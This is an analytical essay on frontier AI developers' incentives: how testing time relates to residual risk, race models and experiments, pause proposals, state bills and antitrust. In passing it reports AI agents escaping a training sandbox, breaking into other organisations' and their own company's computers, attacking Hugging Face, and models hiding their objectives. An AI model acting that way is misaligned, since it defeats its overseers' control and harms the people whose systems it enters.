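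The number of days matters less than how many dangerous systems the tests would catch. Suppose a new system has a probability λ of being dangerous, and the tests catch a fraction β of dangerous systems without ever raising a false alarm. If they find nothing, the remaining risk is

λ(1 − β)/(1 − λβ).

If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, a clean result from tests that catch 80% of dangerous systems lowers that chance to about 2%. A clean result from a shorter round of tests that catches only 30% lowers it to about 7%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that its tests had found no serious danger.

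Developers may also need more time than they used to. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety report, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short document that includes safety results, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until the report appears, outsiders have only the company's word. By the time they can point out a mistake, customers may have built products on the model, which makes withdrawing it more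 expensive.

Google released models much faster in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 16 days, by the count of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If each model needed four weeks of safety tests, Google would usually have had about two in testing at once, so it would have needed more testers or had to accept less thorough checks. It opened one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users at first. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has attributed much of the lab's recent progress to AI that helps build its successors. That may explain why development sped up, but safety testing may not have sped up equally.

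A deadline also raises the standard of evidence needed to stop a launch. Suppose a delay normally costs a company 1 and would avoid a loss of 20 if a warning is right. The company should wait if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. If the delay would also miss an important launch, bringing its total cost to 5, the company will wait only if that chance is above 25%. Its managers may not notice the change, because they are asking for convincing evidence both times.

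A company can guard against this by setting a precise threshold long before it has a launch date. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic made its thresholds less precise in October 2024 by replacing some numerical limits with qualitative ones. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The post points out that Anthropic weakened its policy step by step as its valuation rose, but the valuation was rising for most of the company's history, so almost any change would have coincided with a rise.

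*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on. A company can postpone a goal more easily than a fixed threshold when a launch is close.

### When rivals rush and when they wait

The most common deadline is a competitor's launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each launch an AI system now or test it privately for one period first. A company alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe that costs the company L, and the company then withdraws it. If both companies launch together, they split the profit or the loss. If one launches a safe system first and the other joins later, the first keeps a market share k of more than half.

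Suppose that tests are perfect. Launching now instead of waiting brings an expected extra profit of (1 − λ) − λL. If this is negative, the two companies would earn more between them by waiting. But a company that goes first also gains a larger share of the later market, which is worth

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

Here δ is the weight the company gives to the second period, and ρ measures how similar the two systems' risks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If this gain is bigger than the expected loss, both companies rush.

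Take two identical systems with a 55% chance of being unsafe, and let L = 1, δ = 1 and k = 0.8. These are a company's expected profits:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Company launches now | 0.26 | 0.175 |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn 0.175, when they could have waited and earned 0.225. Both care as much about the second period as the first, so impatience doesn't explain the rush. Caring more about the future would give them even more reason to launch now, because the reward for going first arrives in the second period.

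A company's expectations about its rival can also start a race. Two companies that launch together share the early loss, so each loses half as much as it would by launching alone. If the gain from going first is between half the loss and the whole of it, each company will launch if it expects the other to and wait otherwise. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and a false rumour about a rival's plans could start one.

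Companies are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. If two systems work in much the same way, a company whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too. That gives it more to gain from a head start, because perfect tests would keep an unsafe rival system off the market and leave the company with no competition whether or not it rushed. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the example.

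| Share the first company keeps | Unrelated risks | Half-correlated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Both wait | Depends on expectations | Depends on expectations |
| 80% | Depends on expectations | Depends on expectations | Both rush |
| 90% | Depends on expectations | Both rush | Both rush |

Correlation between the systems' risks greatly increases the gain from going first only when the systems are quite likely to be unsafe. If the chance that a system is unsafe is 55%, the gain is more than twice as large when the risks are identical as when they are unrelated. If the chance is 10%, the gain is only about a ninth larger.

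When safety tests are imperfect, companies may instead wait to learn from each other's mistakes. Suppose that two identical systems have a 63% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems. A company that launches alone expects to earn 0.036, while the one that watches expects 0.074 because it will learn for certain whether its own system is safe. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects 0.047. Neither wants to go first, although one launch would raise their combined profit from 0.094 to 0.11. This reluctance is stronger when the systems are more similar, because a company can learn more about its own system from a rival's launch. If the systems were even more likely to be unsafe, neither company would launch early even if they could coordinate.

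The economists call this standoff "insufficient entry", but they are judging by the companies' profits. They also find that the public does best if nobody launches early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and the two periods matter about equally. Companies that wait for each other may therefore be acting in the public's interest.

In the model, one company's incentives match society's only if it pays the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefits. A developer that keeps a fifth of the value it creates should pay a fifth of the damage. Liability at that level doesn't remove the race between two companies, so the economists also suggest reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that isn't enough, they favour direct regulation.

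It is unclear how much of an advantage a head start gives in practice. Choi and colleagues expect the advantage to come from user data, from AI that helps build the next model, and from the trouble of switching once an assistant has learned a customer's habits. Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, which suggests that a head start helps less than the company might hope. It also means that a company that falls behind can lose customers quickly.

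### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired up volunteers online and asked each to play a technology company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

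A winner could still lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers analysed 338 people's choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings each if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
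| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 units each. Racing was far worse for both when the maximum risk was 90%, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were more common at 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the 10% group later, and it contained a much larger proportion of South Africans. The difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

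The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, which would turn a 50% chance into 70%. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were instead slightly more likely to make another when they were ahead. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

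The experiment suggests that people may copy a rival's risky behaviour even without pressure from investors, and that a harsher penalty may not stop them. Players also tended to follow a rival's safe moves, which is somewhat encouraging for a developer that hopes others will copy its restraint. But we can't use the results to estimate how often Google would copy OpenAI, because the players were volunteers playing for £2, with no safety team, board or lawyers, and their risks in the game could hurt nobody else.

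### What delays have cost

In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic was also closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

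Apparently nobody had ordered the testers to rush, so an outsider looking for evidence of commercial pressure would find no instruction to cut corners.

The delay that Amodei called "painful" cost Anthropic little. By April, the company was on course for $2 billion in annual revenue, so a week's revenue was less than $40 million, and it could keep selling its older models during the delay. The investment round valued the company at more than $60 billion. Developers also often miss their own target dates for other reasons. The story shows Amodei making a good decision under pressure, but a company has much less reason to tell journalists about warnings it overruled.

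OpenAI also chose to wait that summer. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once it had published them. That gave OpenAI more reason to wait than the companies modelled by Choi and colleagues, which can withdraw a release that proves unsafe. OpenAI also lost few sales by waiting, since people could download the model for free. It released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after the postponement.

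Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by keeping Claude Mythos from general release. On 7 April 2026 it revealed that the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its published figures imply that revenue still grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The decision clearly didn't cripple the business, though sales might have risen faster with Mythos on the market.

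Anthropic also kept Mythos available to its own staff, who reported the fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier. It gave up sales but could still use the model to help build the next one. Withholding a model may therefore be a fairly small sacrifice for a company that cares most about reaching AGI first.

A pause in training slows the race. Altman said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to stop training. But Mowshowitz cites OpenAI's impressive Astra model as one reason for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, so the two-week pause didn't stop OpenAI from gaining ground. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because its agents had got into its own systems and another break-in could have brought more lawsuits. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it would have been before such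 an embarrassing failure.

Anthropic's November 2026 pause in the general release of new advanced models would cost the company little if it lasted a few weeks, but could become expensive if it lasted through several launches by rivals. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its payments to cloud providers will continue whether or not it has a new model to sell. In a long pause, it would have to decide how much revenue it was willing to lose for safety.

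## What developers ask for when a rule would bind everyone

Developers often say they can't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. A law that bound every developer would remove that reason, so the rules a company supports, opposes or tries to rewrite can show what else it wants.

In the running example, a developer with a private prize (W) of 4 accepts a risk of up to 13.5% if a rival is certain to build a system with a 10% risk. If a law stops the rival, so that r = 0, the developer's limit falls to 4.8%. A public protected by the same law would accept only 1%. Rivalry explains about 70% of the gap between the developer's 13.5% and the public's 1%, and the private prize explains the rest.

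The public and the developer would both back a law that blocked a system with an 8% risk, but at a 3% risk the public would want to stop the system and the developer would want to release it. Almost anyone can endorse "limits" in general, so the useful evidence is where a developer wants the limit and who it thinks should enforce it.

A company in the lead has an extra reason to like a rule that stops everyone, because it stays in front. If a general halt is worth F to a developer, in customers it keeps for example, its limit becomes

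p\* = (1 + W − F)/(100 + W).

When W = 4, the limit is 2.9% if F = 2 and just under 1% if F = 4, so a leader with a large private prize would ask for almost exactly the rule the public wants. For a company that a halt would hurt (F = −2), the limit is 6.7%. Support for a strict rule is therefore better evidence of caution from a company that is behind.

### Statements and offers from June to September 2026

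On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development if AI began to improve itself too quickly for society to cope. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause for a while if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. This was a forecast rather than a promise, and nobody yet had a system for verifying that a rival had stopped.

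Anthropic argued that if one lab paused alone, it would mostly give the lead to whoever continued. It wanted several well-resourced labs to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but did not answer the magazine's questions about how such a pause would work.

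Anthropic also asked for a law that June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would have to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them.

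A government with the power to block deployment could stop Anthropic's own next product, so Anthropic risks much more by asking for this than by asking for transparency rules. But unless the law counted internal use as deployment, a developer could presumably still train a dangerous model and use it to build the next one.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is less than a request to slow down, since someone could want the tools to exist but hope they are never used. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would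 like labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September, in an essay whose reception Gibson (2026) describes in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

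The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The limits on progress depended on other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government support.

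Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. But the first goal it lists is building an automated AI researcher, so OpenAI was asking for common rules on self-improving AI while making that kind of AI its priority.

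On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

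Because the main American developers all signed together, none would have fallen behind the others by accepting stricter terms. But fear of Chinese competitors could still have deterred them, and the administration wanted light requirements, so the weak text is poor evidence of what the companies would have accepted.

### The proposals of November and December

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss means a better model.

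Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on the company's behalf. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

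That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did suggest something to measure. But the details of the measurement could decide which company has to stop. Models read text in fragments called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same page. If OpenAI divides the page into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If Anthropic uses 1,250, its loss is 0.56. A rule that stopped training when loss fell below 0.68 per token would stop Anthropic and let OpenAI continue. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. The adjustment is easy if both companies agree to measure loss per word instead.

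Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, raised problems that changing the units would not solve. A company could deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting text while barely harming the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining would also leave later training unrestricted, and researchers could keep improving their methods, then advance quickly when the limit was lifted.

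Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would favour whichever company gained the most from that stage.

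Amodei outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the whole frontier. Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.

The choice between a speed limit and a ceiling on ability affects who benefits. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale, a follower's scores 90, and both gain 10 points a month. If a law halves that rate, the leader stays 10 points ahead. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110, the follower catches up within two months. In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress when Anthropic was, in Karpf's judgement, winning the race. OpenAI's proposal relies on ceilings that rise as safeguards improve. Each company asked for roughly what would suit it commercially, although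 there are also obvious safety reasons to use a speed limit against runaway self-improvement and a ceiling to hold back progress until safeguards improve.

An alternative is to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a company where that share falls from 66% to 20% and 51% is used to serve customers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

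Such checks work best when training a frontier model takes an enormous, visible amount of computing power. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that a developer outside the agreement could therefore build something dangerous on an unmonitored cluster. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models might still have used more. The disclosure also shows why the choice of threshold matters, since most of those models would not exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's June framework sets its threshold at 10^25.

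Here is how the two most active companies' actions compare with their offers.

| | Done without waiting for rivals | Offered on condition, or requested for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began working with embedded evaluators, published its loss curve, paused general release of new advanced models | A verified joint slowdown, government power to block deployment, legal limits on pace |
| OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, published its loss curve | Common limits on capability, shared standards and incident reporting |

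OpenAI paused in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Google and Meta took part mainly by signing the accord, though some of their senior employees also signed the petition.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its computing power.

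METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such access can work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

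Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that evaluators can stay independent without the force of law. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators will depend on Anthropic's funders if those funders pay them as much as Anthropic's staff earn, and will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

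When an evaluator replaces the developer as the speaker in the cheap-talk model, what the public learns depends on the evaluator's bias. An evaluator with a bias of 0.01 can send the public up to seven distinct messages, compared with three for a developer with a bias of 0.05. An evaluator who fears losing access or wants a job at the company may have a bias closer to the developer's.

Amodei asks governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which partly answers Karpf. A legal requirement would stop a developer from throwing its evaluators out after a bad report. Governments would also need to specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who decides what they may publish, since Anthropic currently has the right to redact anything that isn't already public.

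### How the companies treated actual bills

Legislators had already proposed rules that would bind developers and their rivals alike. California's SB 1047 of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent and companies out of California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered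 only the largest models and ignored how people used them.

Anthropic took a position between the two sides. It first asked legislators to weaken the bill, especially by removing the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. After they amended it, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models in advance, which is close to the power it had argued against. The company may have changed its mind because its models had become more dangerous, as it says, but it had also become a market leader in the meantime.

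Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires developers to disclose more but does not require them to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed the bill later in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

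The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The maximum fine for a repeated violation fell from $30 million to $3 million, which is about what Anthropic earned every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed version but still wanted a federal law.

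The companies have differed more over federal preemption, in which a national law stops states from making their own. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it in March 2025. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed that ban because it offered no federal rules in exchange. He now wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under its June framework, Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the safety functions the law covered.

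The industry has spent some of its political money on resisting state laws. Leading the Future, a political action committee, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Much of its funding came from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman and his wife. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

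Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits and is a major funder of a campaign against a safety law's author. These positions can be consistent, since Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the money came from the Brockmans, not OpenAI. But they have helped resist specific laws, and outsiders can't yet tell which national limits they would accept.

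Nearly all the developers accept rules that require them to publish information. They disagree about rules that would let a government stop a release or make a company pay for harm. Even Amodei, who supports liability, wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A developer that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss. The scheme described earlier, in which the whole industry pays when one company goes bankrupt, would also conflict with this principle, because careful companies would pay for a rival's fault.

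Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt companies that have less than $500 million in AI revenue and spend less than $1 billion on AI research, so the rules are not an obvious way to keep small competitors out. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds in existing bills spare them the extra work.

### Whether competition law forbids a joint pause

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The main American obstacle is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is formally an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might reject it without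 considering whether it made anyone safer.

A court might refuse to count safety as a benefit even if it weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

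The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause development of similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is harder to defend. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest. The features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating, also prove that an illegal agreement exists.

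Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but a much weaker excuse for failing to support public rules. As Felstead notes, if Congress ordered developers to stop at a particular threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Competitors can also lobby together for such a law, because under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine the Sherman Act generally does not apply to joint requests for legislation, even if it would reduce competition.

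Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would reduce the legal risk, though states and private plaintiffs could still sue. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a safety pause. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. The public has reason to share that worry, since companies that agree to release fewer products can also charge more for those they already sell.

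### Telling a sincere offer from a cheap one

Some critics think developers make these offers because nobody will accept them. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June statement was not a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. If he is right that a slowdown won't happen, the offer cost Anthropic almost nothing. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 2% chance that its rivals agree. The offer then costs $200 million on average, and the good publicity might be worth more than that. With a 50% chance of agreement, the average cost would be $5 billion.

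A developer that sincerely offers to accept a rule binding everyone would try to make agreement easier. By this standard, the developers' record is mixed. Amodei went from a general plan in September to an outline for legislation in November. OpenAI published figures that labs rarely share, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's within two weeks. Those steps make an agreement easier, but OpenAI's proposal still has no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty.

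The June statement also made people suspicious because it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Publicity before the sale can't explain everything, though, because Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and published its loss curve after its shares had begun trading. Altman did delay OpenAI's share sale, saying that the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions". The delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

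Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which has already adopted the tests and audits it wants the government to require of everyone. If a new rule costs each company $100 million a year and Anthropic already spends that much, only its rivals face a new expense. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. But Karpf's argument is weaker for the power to block dangerous models, because that power would first threaten the company with the most advanced model.

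Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on liability and state laws, but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". In his view, Anthropic encourages others to improve their precautions but also to race towards superintelligence, and the precautions aren't good enough to make up for the race. He agrees with Amodei that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

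The developers may also face a real coordination problem, as the petition's signatories say. That would explain the support from employees at competing companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests for rules that would restrain them. It explains less well why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have bound their American rivals too. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the White House brought the companies together that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns several months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. Competition can make it more expensive for executives to act on a warning, but it doesn't stop them from listening to one.

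Developers' responses to a bill with a numerical risk limit would distinguish these readings better than another essay would. In the running example, if a developer supported a law that blocked its own system at a 3% risk, its private prize could be no more than about 2, assuming it gained nothing from a general halt. If Congress gave safety agreements narrow protection from competition law, companies held back only by legal risk should sign one quickly, while those using the law as an excuse would find another reason not to sign.

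A change in which company leads would help show whether a developer wants a limit out of caution or to protect its lead. A general halt helps the leading company and can hurt those behind it. If Google or OpenAI clearly overtook Anthropic and Amodei still asked for a speed limit, he would be asking for a rule that kept his own company behind.

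## Estimating the size of the gap

Nobody has measured how much more risk a frontier developer accepts than the public would. Secrecy is one reason, but even someone who could watch every decision inside a company would face what economists call an identification problem, because very different motives can lead to the same decision.

Suppose three developers each release a system with an 8% risk of catastrophe.

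- Developer A knows the risk and expects no rival to build anything similar. Its private prize, W, is 10, so it accepts a risk of up to 11/110, or 10%.
- Developer B also knows the risk but gains nothing extra from winning. It is certain that a rival would otherwise release a system with a 10% risk, so its limit is 10% too.
- Developer C has no private prize and fears no rival. It shares the public's limit of 1% but wrongly puts the risk at 0.5%.

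The three look identical from the outside but need different remedies. A law that stopped the rival would cut B's limit to 1% but leave A's at 10%. A test that revealed the true risk would stop only C.

An outsider can tell such motives apart only when an event changes one of them and leaves the rest alone. Anthropic's stock-market listing changed what its founders and staff stood to gain, but the company paused the general release of new advanced models over safety in the same month, and nobody can say what it would have done without the listing.

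### How economists have measured bias in other experts

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits for investors, but the analysts' employers often want business from those companies. In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk measured the resulting optimism as the forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price. Between 1980 and 2005, forecasts for large companies were too high by an average of nearly 3% of the share price.

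Honest optimism could produce the same error, so the economists studied 15 mergers between brokerage firms, which changed analysts' incentives but not the prospects of the companies they covered. If both firms had an analyst covering the same oil company, for example, one of the two usually lost the job. When a company lost about one analyst this way, the bias in forecasts about it rose by 0.15 percentage points relative to similar companies, even in forecasts from brokerages that hadn't merged. The effect was much larger where five or fewer analysts had covered the company. Simply comparing companies with many analysts to those with few showed an effect of at most 0.02 points.

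Even detailed data may not settle the question. In *An Empirical Model of Stock Analysts' Recommendations*, Bajari and Krainer (2004) collected 12,719 recommendations on technology companies from 1998 to 2003. They used each brokerage's earnings forecast as a sign of its sincere view, and checked whether the brokerage had an investment-banking deal with the company it was rating. In most versions of the analysis, deals had no statistically significant link to recommendations.

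Yet in this period the analyst Henry Blodget rated a share a long-term buy while privately calling it "such a piece of crap", as Blanes i Vidal (2003) recounts in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*. Counting deals may have been the wrong approach, since a brokerage can also flatter a company in the hope of winning a first deal. And if earnings forecasts are biased too, using them to represent sincere belief hides part of the bias.

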